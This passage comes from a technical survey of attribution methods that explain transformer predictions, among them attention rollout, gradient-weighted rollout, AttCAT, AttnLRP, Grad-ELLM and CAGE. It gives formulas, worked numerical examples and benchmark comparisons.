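Grad-SAM dates from 2021, and its experiments cover only BERT. For decoder-only models, Huang and Chan combine gradients with attention in a method called Grad-ELLM, while Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, returned to attention weights without gradients. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head *h* in each layer *l*. The score of a token, or of a longer passage, is

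$$s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}$$

where $a_{lh}$ is the attention that the head pays to it, averaged over the tokens of the generated answer.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random parts of 2,000 example texts, 32 times each, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. This takes about 64,000 passes through the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer from Llama-3.1-8B then took less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights.

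The heads differed greatly. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads did poorly on this model. On both Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 did about as well as a method that hides parts of the text many times for every new answer. AT2 also consistently beat a gradient score.

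This partly answers the critics of 2019, since attention weights can predict the effect of removing text once one knows which heads to use. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 to predict these effects and then evaluated it on them, which gives it an advantage over methods without that training. Their gradient baseline was the L1 norm of the gradient at the embeddings, which ignores the sign. They did not compare AT2 with attention × gradient, so it is unclear whether learned coefficients are better than the weights that gradients provide for each text without training.

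## Combining scores across layers

A 12-layer model has 12 sets of attention maps, but a heatmap shows one score per token. Grad-SAM adds the layers with equal weight. Averaging them would give the same ranking, since it only divides every sum by the same number. Both methods treat the column for "dull" in layer 8 as if it represented only that word, although earlier layers have mixed in content from other tokens. Multiplying the maps as matrices accounts for this mixing by dividing layer 8's attention to the position of "dull" among the tokens that supplied that position's content in layers 1 to 7.

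### Attention rollout

The best-known product of this kind is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. For each layer *l*, it averages the attention maps of all heads into one matrix $W_l$. It then mixes this matrix with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies the results from the last layer down to the first:

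$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix represents the skip connection. Rollout assumes that half of each position's content comes from the position itself and half from attention. The entry $R_{ij}$ is then the share of input token *j* in the final hidden state at position *i*.

Suppose a two-layer model classifies the text "not dull" from its final hidden state at "dull". In layer 1, both positions put 0.8 of their attention on "not" and 0.2 on "dull". In layer 2, "not" puts 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on "dull", while "dull" puts 0.2 on "not" and 0.8 on itself. After mixing with the identity matrix, the product is

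$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.20\\0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

In the bottom row, "not" has a score of 0.45. Of this, 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) comes from content that moved to the position of "dull" in layer 1 and stayed there, and 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) comes from content that moved in layer 2. The score for "not" would be only 0.1 using the last layer alone, and 0.25 using the average of the two layers.

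The formula contains no logit, so "not" scores 0.45 whether the heatmap is meant to explain "positive" or "negative". Chefer and colleagues note that rollout can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel add up instead. The equal split between attention and the skip connection is also an assumption. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on BERT that found about three times as much information flow through skip connections as through attention heads. With weights of 0.25 for attention and 0.75 for the skip connection, the score of "not" would fall from 0.45 to 0.24.

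Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and compared the change in the model's output with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout through all six layers and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. But the first layer's raw attention reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout, without combining any layers on this task. On a DistilBERT model for film reviews, both rollout (0.13) and last-layer attention (0.09) had a very low correlation with input gradients.

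They also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each token. It did about as well in the verb test (0.70), but its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

Rollout needs a correction before it can work on decoder-only models. Abnar and Zuidema warn that masking later tokens biases the scores towards the beginning of the text. For example, if the second token always divides its attention equally between the first token and itself, it keeps 75% of its own content in each layer. After 12 layers, only 3% is left, and the other 97% of its score goes to the first token. *AtMan* (2023) reports an attempt to adapt rollout to a generative decoder. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the adapted version reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which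 suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures the effect on the output.

Researchers still use rollout, sometimes interpreting it more narrowly. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to regression models and states that words such as "influence" describe only the rollout matrix, not how the hidden states develop.

### Making the product depend on the class

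In 2021, Chefer and colleagues published two methods that keep rollout's matrix product but weight each layer's map by gradients of the chosen class's score. The earlier one, Transformer attribution, combines these gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 0.3, they receive 0.2 and 0.1. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

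Skip connections can make individual relevance values very large even though their total is correct. If one branch carries 1,000 and the other −999, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches so that the total relevance of each stays between zero and the amount that came in.

Write $G_l$ for the gradients of the class logit at layer *l*'s attention weights and $P_l$ for the relevance of those weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Transformer attribution computes

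$$B_l=\mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(G_l\odot P_l), \qquad C=(I+B_L)\cdots(I+B_1)$$

The [CLS] row of *C*, without the special tokens, is the heatmap.

LRP needs a suitable rule for every component of a model, and the rules in Transformer attribution cover only self-attention. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) therefore replaces the relevance $P_l$ with the attention weights. This version, often called gradient-weighted rollout, uses attention × gradient with negative values set to zero, the same entries that Grad-SAM computes. Grad-SAM adds all the rows in all the layers, whereas gradient-weighted rollout multiplies the layers' matrices and keeps the [CLS] row.

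In the example, suppose the products of attention and gradient for "positive" are 0.1 for "not" and −0.2 for "dull" in layer 2, at the position the classifier reads. In layer 1, let them be 0.4 and −0.1 at the position of "dull", and 0.2 and 0 at the position of "not". After clipping, the final row is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0\\0.4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&1\end{pmatrix}$$

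For "negative", all the signs flip and the row becomes (0, 1.32), so "not" now gets credit for only one of the two classes. The large score for "dull" comes mainly from the identity matrix, which adds 1 at the position the classifier reads. In BERT that position is [CLS], which the heatmap leaves out, but in a decoder-only classifier it is the last token of the input.

### What the identity matrix does

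Without the identity matrix, a single layer whose clipped map is all zeros would erase the scores from every other layer. With it, such a layer passes them on unchanged. Multiplying out two layers also shows how this kind of product relates to simple addition:

$$(I+B_2)(I+B_1)=I+B_1+B_2+B_2B_1$$

The product contains the sum of the layers, plus a term for paths that use attention in both layers. This last term matters more when the entries are larger. If every row of every $B_l$ sums to 0.01, the single-layer terms of a 12-layer model add up to 0.12 per row, and the paths through two or more layers add less than 0.007. If the rows sum to 1, as they do for raw attention, the single-layer terms add up to 12 and the longer paths to 4,083. Chefer and colleagues note that gradient weighting usually makes the entries small, so gradient-weighted rollout may be close to adding the [CLS] rows of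 all layers.

Longer paths also count some effects twice. The gradient at an attention weight in layer 1 already measures that weight's effect on the logit through all later layers, so multiplying by $B_2$ applies layer 2's effect again. The resulting scores can rank tokens, but they do not estimate how much of the logit each token contributed.

Gradient-weighted rollout also works with cross-attention, in which one sequence draws on another. For a caption and an image, it keeps one map for each pairing of text and image. The text-to-text and image-to-image maps start as identity matrices, and the maps between text and image start at zero. When the caption's tokens attend to image patches through a clipped map *B*, the text-to-image map changes as follows:

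$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{T}\,B\,\bar R^{ii}$$

The factor $\bar R^{ii}$ accounts for earlier mixing among the patches, and $\bar R^{tt}$ for earlier mixing among the words. The bars mean that the method first rescales each row's context to sum to 1, so that the context counts as much as the token's own content. In encoder-decoder models, the same rule gives each output position a score for every input token.

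### How the class-specific products performed

For text, Chefer and colleagues tested Transformer attribution on the film reviews in ERASER, using a BERT model fine-tuned on 1,600 of them. They took the 10 to 80 highest-scored tokens of each test review and measured their overlap with passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. This overlap measures how plausible the scores are to people, but not how faithfully they reflect the model's computation. At every cut-off, Transformer attribution beat all the baselines, including raw attention, rollout and a Grad-CAM version based on the [CLS] row of the last attention layer.

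Their image experiments help separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of weighting them. In the masking test, where lower scores are better, the full method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and Grad-CAM 34.1. When the full method's combination of gradients and relevance used only the last layer, it scored 18.0. Multiplying the layers therefore improved the score by just one point. Grad-CAM also used only the last layer, so its poor score must come mainly from how it weighted that layer, not from ignoring the other 11.

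### AttCAT: adding signed scores

Qiang and colleagues chose addition and kept the negative scores. Their method for BERT-style models starts with gradient × input at every hidden state, which they call CAT, for class activation tokens. AttCAT multiplies this by an attention weight and adds up the layers. With $h_i^l$ as the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, $g_i^l$ as the gradient of the logit at that state, and $a_i^l$ as the token's attention weight averaged over heads, the score is

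$$s_i=\sum_l a_i^l\,(g_i^l\cdot h_i^l)$$

The published definition of AttCAT leaves two details to the implementer. It multiplies the hidden state and its gradient channel by channel, which gives a vector, so the dot product above is an interpretation. It also doesn't specify how to reduce a token's row of attention weights to the single number $a_i^l$.

Qiang and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "i do not like this movie", which BERT classified as negative. The normalized scores below are from five of the 12 layers, and the totals cover all 12.

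| Layer | i | do | not | like | this | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 8 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Rollout | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

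The sum makes sense for the two main words, because "not" supports the negative label and "like" counts against it. A heatmap from layer 5 alone would have shown "like" as evidence for "negative". But the total for "this" is −0.27, which is hard to explain for a word with no obvious sentiment.

The row of zeros for rollout is weak evidence against multiplication. Qiang and colleagues attribute it to the small scores in the deepest layers, where hidden states tend to resemble each other. But no score in the table exceeds 0.2 in absolute value, and twelve factors of 0.2 multiply to only 0.000000004. Standard rollout adds the identity matrix at each layer to keep the product from shrinking this way. The zeros in layer 12 also have a simpler cause, since CAT, like Grad-CAM, produces zeros at the last layer of a [CLS] classifier.

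Adding scores across layers also distorts the result, because skip connections carry much of each hidden state into the next layer. If a token's vector passed through all 12 layers unchanged and affected the output only from its own position, CAT would give it the same score 12 times and add them. AttCAT's total therefore favours information that stays in place for many layers, and 0.72 is not a share of the logit.

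In the deletion test, Qiang and colleagues removed between 0% and 100% of the top-scored words in steps of ten percentage points. They averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability to get a measure called AOPC, for which higher values are better.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.286 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.331 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.351 | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.310 |
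| Transformer attribution | 0.354 | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.421 |
| CAT | 0.352 | 0.157 | 0.134 | 0.406 |
| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 0.528 |

On IMDB's long film reviews, AttCAT scored 0.528 and Transformer attribution 0.421. CAT scored 0.406, so the attention weights account for AttCAT's gain. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, AttCAT scored slightly lower than Transformer attribution, 0.139 to 0.145. The QQP results are weak evidence about which method is better, because all the methods scored within about 0.01 of each other and AttCAT did best on a second measure that masks words instead of deleting them.

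Qiang and colleagues also checked how much the token rankings change with the class. On SST-2, the rank correlation between classes was 0.336 for Transformer attribution and 0.018 for AttCAT. An LRP variant that uses only the last layer reached 0.955, so it produced nearly the same heatmap for both classes.

Two recent methods for Vision Transformers also average over layers. *GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the class gradient at the [CLS] query with each patch's key, then spreads the result through the lower layers' attention. Its overlap with labelled objects was best when those layers were averaged (68.2%, against 65.1% when they were multiplied). *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the attention weights and averages only the clipped gradients, which lets it process 96 images per second, against 21 for gradient-weighted rollout.

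### AttnLRP: one backward pass with revised rules

A different solution is to avoid separate layer maps altogether. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate relevance from the logit to the input embeddings and add it up over each token's channels. Early versions of LRP for transformers covered only part of the network. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, some of them left out the feed-forward blocks. AttnLRP has a rule for each operation:

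- **Linear layers** divide relevance among their inputs in proportion to what each contributed.
- **Activation functions** with one input and one output pass relevance on unchanged.
- **Products of attention weights and value vectors** give half the relevance to each factor, as do products of queries and keys.
- **Normalization layers** pass relevance on unchanged, as if the number they divide by were a constant.
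- **Softmax** gives its input $x_i$ the relevance $x_i(R_i - p_i\sum_j R_j)$, where $p_i$ is the softmax output and $R_i$ is that output's relevance.

The normalization rule addresses the problem that makes gradient × input uninformative just before a normalization layer. The softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. Sending relevance through the softmax also lets AttnLRP credit a token for changing where other positions attend, an effect that attention × gradient leaves out.

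Implementing AttnLRP only requires modifying the gradient at certain operations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this form of LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so it is closely related to gradient × input. With a common memory-saving technique, AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the text's length.

Achtibat and colleagues tested it on larger models than the BERT studies had used. For Llama 2 7B, they replaced tokens from the most to the least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. Random scores give an area of about zero. For Mixtral 8x7B, they measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a question from SQuAD v2.

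| Method | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM, last attention map | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP did best in all three columns. Gradient-weighted rollout came fairly close on Wikipedia and SQuAD, even though it follows only attention. Grad-CAM did worse than random scores on IMDB but found most of the answers in SQuAD. Perhaps the last layer's attention is enough to locate a short answer in a passage but not to identify which words in a whole review led to its classification. The SQuAD test again measures plausibility, because it assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer.

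### Objections to AttnLRP and recent extensions

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule that splits products in half can give different scores when the same product is computed in a different order. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program computes 2 × 3 first, the rule assigns the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. For two small image classifiers that computed identical outputs in a different order, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79. These classifiers had no softmax in their attention, so the result does not carry over directly to standard transformers.

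You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. They masked one token at a time in BERT's input and correlated the change in the logit with each method's scores. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. Skipping the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, the two LRP variants were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

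These correlations don't settle which method is more faithful. When You et al. removed many tokens in order, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). Ranking tokens by the effect of masking each one alone, which was the reference for the correlations, scored only 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB. Repetition in long reviews may again explain the low IMDB score. The experiments also cover only BERT, whereas AttnLRP had a clear lead over CP-LRP on Llama 2.

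Other work extends the LRP rules. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding and so lose the relevance that belongs to word order. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations recorded for automatic differentiation, so it doesn't need separate rules for each architecture.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model is generating an answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to language model failures on realistic benchmarks, explaining the difference between the logit of the wrong token and that of an alternative.

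## Decoder-only models and answers of many tokens

A decoder-only model has no [CLS] token and usually no classification head. To classify a film review, a user puts the review in a prompt that asks for one word, "Positive" or "Negative". The heatmap then explains the logit for that word at the last position of the prompt. If the model generates more tokens, each one needs its own heatmap, and the generated tokens before it become part of the input.

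The prompt also affects how to interpret the heatmap. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, told the model that it was a sentiment classifier and had to answer with a single word. For Llama, they ended the prompt with the markers that open the assistant's turn, because Llama would otherwise generate these markers first. The logit for "Negative" therefore comes from the hidden state at a formatting marker, which receives information from the review only through attention. The instructions and markers also receive attribution scores. A display that hides them and rescales the remaining scores can show brightly coloured words in the review even if the instructions received most of the attribution.

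Targets other than a single logit are possible. After "The film was", a model might assign equal probability to "dull" and "boring", and the logit for "dull" alone would not show why the model predicted a negative word. Liu and colleagues also compute gradients for the whole next-token distribution and for the model's uncertainty. In deletion tests on six models and two datasets, these targets did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

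### Grad-ELLM step by step

Like HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues built for decoder-only models, Grad-ELLM explains one generated token at a time, but it stays closer to Grad-CAM's weighted sum. Huang and Chan adapted it from Grad-ECLIP, a method for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The computation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and any tokens it has already written, and take the logit *y* of the next token.
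2. In one layer, compute the gradient of *y* with respect to the attention output at the last position. This gives a weight $w_c$ for each channel *c*.
3. Take the attention weight $\lambda_i$ that the last position puts on each token *i*.
4. Multiply each channel of the token's value vector by both weights, sum over channels and apply ReLU.
5. Repeat this for the chosen layers and add up the results.

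For one layer, the score of token *i* is

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Grad-ELLM uses the value vectors as the feature map. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over all positions, but Grad-ELLM takes them at only one position, so it doesn't need to average them.

The formula is less new than it looks. Each head has its own attention weights and its own share of the channels. Write $w^h$ and $v_i^h$ for head *h*'s share of the gradient and the value vector, and *t* for the last position. With ordinary softmax weights, the sum inside the ReLU is

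$$\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}=\sum_h A^h_{ti}\,(w^h\cdot v^h_i)=\sum_h A^h_{ti}\,G^h_{ti}$$

where $G^h_{ti}$ is the gradient of the logit at the attention weight $A^h_{ti}$. This is attention × gradient at the last position, summed over heads. For the head in the "oddly charming mess" example, it gives the same 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10 as before, and ReLU then sets the score of "mess" to zero.

Grad-SAM starts from the same products but clips the gradients in every head and adds up all the rows of the attention maps. Grad-ELLM adds the heads before clipping, so a token that supports the output through one head and counts against it through another gets its net score. It also keeps only the last row. If information about "not" moves to the position of "dull" in layer 5, and the last position draws on "dull" in layer 20, then "dull" gets the credit in layer 20, and adding more layers does not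 correct this.

Huang and Chan justify the sum over layers by writing the final hidden state as the token's embedding plus the attention outputs of all layers. This leaves out the feed-forward blocks and treats the logit as a plain sum of these parts, although the model normalizes the hidden state first. Under these assumptions, the gradient would be identical in every layer, and the method would not need backpropagation. The actual gradient passes through all the later blocks, so the method takes more of the network into account than its derivation does.

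In one negative film review, Grad-ELLM highlighted "very little positive", while the last layer's attention highlighted only "positive". Grad-ELLM's heatmap fits the model's answer better, but one plausible example is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Loosened attention weights

By default, Grad-ELLM does not use the softmax weights. Softmax often puts nearly all the attention on a few tokens, which leaves most of the heatmap blank. Huang and Chan therefore replace it with the dot products of queries and keys, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

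$$\lambda_i=\frac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j},\qquad s_i=q_t\cdot k_i$$

They call this loosening. They reason that it reveals tokens that received little attention but resemble an attended token, and so probably contain similar information.

Suppose the three words in the example had scores of 10, 6 and 2 before the softmax, with the same gradients as before.

| | oddly | charming | mess |
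|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Loosened weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient at the weight | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Softmax weight × gradient | 0.098 | 0.036 | −0.0003 |
| Loosened weight × gradient | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

With softmax weights, "oddly" ranks first. After loosening, "charming" scores ten times as high as "oddly", although it received less than 2% of the attention.

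Loosening breaks the equality with attention × gradient because the model never used the loosened weights to add up the value vectors. The softmax products sum to 0.13, which is gradient × input for the head's output, while the loosened products sum to 1.1, which corresponds to nothing in the model's computation. The loosened weights also don't sum to one, so in a review of 1,000 tokens they could easily add up to several hundred. The token with the lowest score always gets zero, even if its value vector has a large effect.

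Huang and Chan tested loosening on film reviews and found that Grad-ELLM did better with the ordinary softmax weights in both deletion and insertion tests. In the deletion test, they removed tokens from the highest score to the lowest and tracked how often the model's label flipped, so higher numbers are better. In the insertion test, they added tokens in the same order, and lower numbers are better. On Llama, the deletion score for IMDb was 0.224 with loosening and 0.266 without it, and for SST-2 it was 0.328 with loosening and 0.364 without it. The insertion scores averaged 0.155 with loosening and 0.131 without it.

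On Mistral, another open model, loosening made almost no difference to deletion on IMDb (0.245 against 0.241) and improved insertion (0.098 against 0.120). Huang and Chan attribute the weaker results to their dense heatmaps, in which a little noise can change the order of many similar scores. They keep loosening because Grad-ELLM does well on their own metric, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The softmax version is the better choice for interpreting a score as a token's contribution.

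### Running time and the choice of layers

Grad-ELLM needs only one backward pass for each generated token. Value Zeroing blanks out tokens one at a time and measures how the output changes, so it needs many forward passes for each generated token. Huang and Chan consider this too much computation to be practical for long texts. Grad-ELLM still takes longer for longer answers. If every step took half a second, the heatmaps for an answer of 100 tokens would take 50 seconds.

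The user can also choose how many layers to add up. Huang and Chan use 32 by default, to include as much information as possible. Anyone who chooses a different number by comparing faithfulness scores should report results on texts that weren't used for the choice, because the best of several scores on the same texts will overstate how faithful the method is.

### Influence that passes through earlier tokens

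Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. For example, a user asks, "A pen costs 3 dollars. Ana buys 4 pens. She pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" The model writes, "The pens cost 12 dollars. Ana gets 8 dollars back." A heatmap for the token "8" might highlight "12" and "20", because that step requires little else. The heatmap may be faithful to that step, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the price of a pen.

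A matrix can show the attribution scores for the whole answer, with one row for each generated token and one column for each token before it, whether from the prompt or the answer. For readability, the following matrix uses sentences instead of tokens and leaves out the question. The scores are invented, and each row sums to one.

| Generated sentence | Pen costs 3 | Buys 4 pens | Pays with 20 | Pens cost 12 |
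|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pens cost 12 dollars | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Ana gets 8 dollars back | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A common way to explain the final sentence is to take its row, discard the column for generated text and keep the three prompt scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution. Here the 20-dollar note gets three quarters of the prompt's total score. The price and the number of pens look almost irrelevant, because they affect the final sentence through the 12 dollars, whose score is in the discarded column.

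Adding up the rows to explain a longer output has the same problem, because each row still omits the influence of earlier generated text. Errors can also build up over several steps, with no single token where the model clearly went wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* reports that its token-level heatmaps left a substantial share of failures unexplained, especially in mathematics, and suggests comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead.

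### CAGE: following the paths through an answer

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps the discarded column. It treats the matrix as a graph with arrows from earlier text to later text. Any attribution method can supply the scores. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, divides each row by its sum, and then passes the score of each generated sentence back to the text that influenced it.

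In the example, 0.6 of the final sentence's score goes to "The pens cost 12 dollars", and half of that sentence's score goes to the price. The price therefore gets 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35. The number of pens also gets 0.35, and the 20-dollar note stays at 0.30. All three facts now have similar scores, which sum to one.

For longer answers, a path can pass through many generated tokens. With *A* as the full matrix, including rows of zeros for the prompt, the sum over all paths is

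$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The power $A^2$ covers paths with two arrows, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The series ends because no arrow points back in time. Another formula in the paper, read literally, leaves out paths through more than one intermediate token. If a third generated sentence depended only on the second, and the second only on the first, that formula would give the prompt a score of zero. Anyone reimplementing CAGE should use the matrix formula.

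CAGE resembles attention rollout, except that it multiplies influence along the tokens of an answer instead of the layers of a network. Like rollout, it requires every row to sum to one, so it traces all of a sentence's score back to the prompt, even if the sentence is a stock phrase like "Let me work this out" or comes mostly from what the model learned in training.

### How much CAGE improves the scores

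Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution for five underlying methods. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored sentence, and recorded the probability of the original output. RISE is the area under the resulting curve. MAS also reflects whether the size of the scores matches the drop in probability. Lower values are better for both. The table gives the RISE results on MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts and reasoning steps.

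| Underlying method | Llama 3 8B, row | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, row | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Sentence masking | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

CAGE won all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA and Facts, a task in which the model lists some of the statements in its prompt, with an average gain of 11%. The 40 wins are not independent, since they reuse the same texts and the two measures rely on the same deletions. The result was the same with two smaller models. Some gains were tiny, such as a change from 0.185 to 0.184 for context length probing on Facts with Qwen.

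The underlying method still matters more than the graph, which can pass on only the information in its rows. On Llama, sentence masking without CAGE scored 0.341, much better than integrated gradients with CAGE at 0.412 (lower is better). On Qwen, the gradient-based methods gained less from CAGE than sentence masking did.

The abstract's larger figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different measure. Walker and Ewetz inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." into arithmetic problems and checked how evenly the attribution covered the original sentences. A sentence counted as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With sentence masking on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, coverage rose from 0.191 to 0.442. But the measure assumes that the model relied about equally on every original sentence,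 so it favours a method that spreads scores along many paths.

Walker and Ewetz also tested removing the row normalization, which lets scores grow at every step. If each row summed to 3, the paths with two arrows would carry a total of 9. With sentence masking on Qwen 3 8B, the RISE score worsened from 0.186 to 0.212. They conclude that removing the normalization consistently hurts, but for attention × integrated gradients the score improved slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. Allowing negative scores as well can make signs flip repeatedly along a path, so CAGE drops them and loses the evidence against the output.

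All these experiments score sentences. For gradient-based methods, Walker and Ewetz compute token scores and then average them over each pair of sentences. The results therefore support using CAGE to find relevant sentences, but provide less evidence about heatmaps that colour single tokens.

### Explaining a whole response at once

Computing a separate row for every token becomes slow when a model writes thousands of them. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) present FlashTrace, which scores a span of output tokens together, then traces the importance of the reasoning tokens back towards the prompt. They report that it runs more than 130 times as fast as existing methods and that even one step of this tracing improved faithfulness. They also say older methods tend to assign importance to the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input.

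*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the graph by changing the target to the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response, including the reasoning. In the pen example, the price gets credit without any tracing through the answer, because it affects the probability of "12", which counts toward the total. If the target were only the final sentence, with the earlier one held fixed, the price would again get little credit.

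DeltaTrace runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the chosen tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It keeps the response the same in both runs and divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the tokens. It uses the slope of the line between the two runs instead of the gradient at one point. In the earlier example, where the logit is $x^2$ and $x$ moves from 0 to 3, this slope is 9/3 = 3. Multiplying the slope by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of 9, whereas gradient × input gave 18.

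Attention requires a rule for products because the weights and the value vectors both change. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other factor:

$$\underbrace{0.4\times 2}_{\text{average weight × change in value}}+\underbrace{2\times 0.4}_{\text{average value × change in weight}}=1.6$$

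The token scores can be positive or negative, and they sum exactly to the measured difference, but how that total is split remains a convention. For example, when a program multiplies three factors that rise from 0 to 2, 3 and 4, the split depends on which two it multiplies first. You et al. found the same problem in AttnLRP.

On 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score (lower is better) of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. Its biggest improvement over FlashTrace was on mathematics problems, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. On a retrieval task with eight requested items, it did worse than FlashTrace, scoring 0.429 against 0.352. The test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which probably gives DeltaTrace some advantage.

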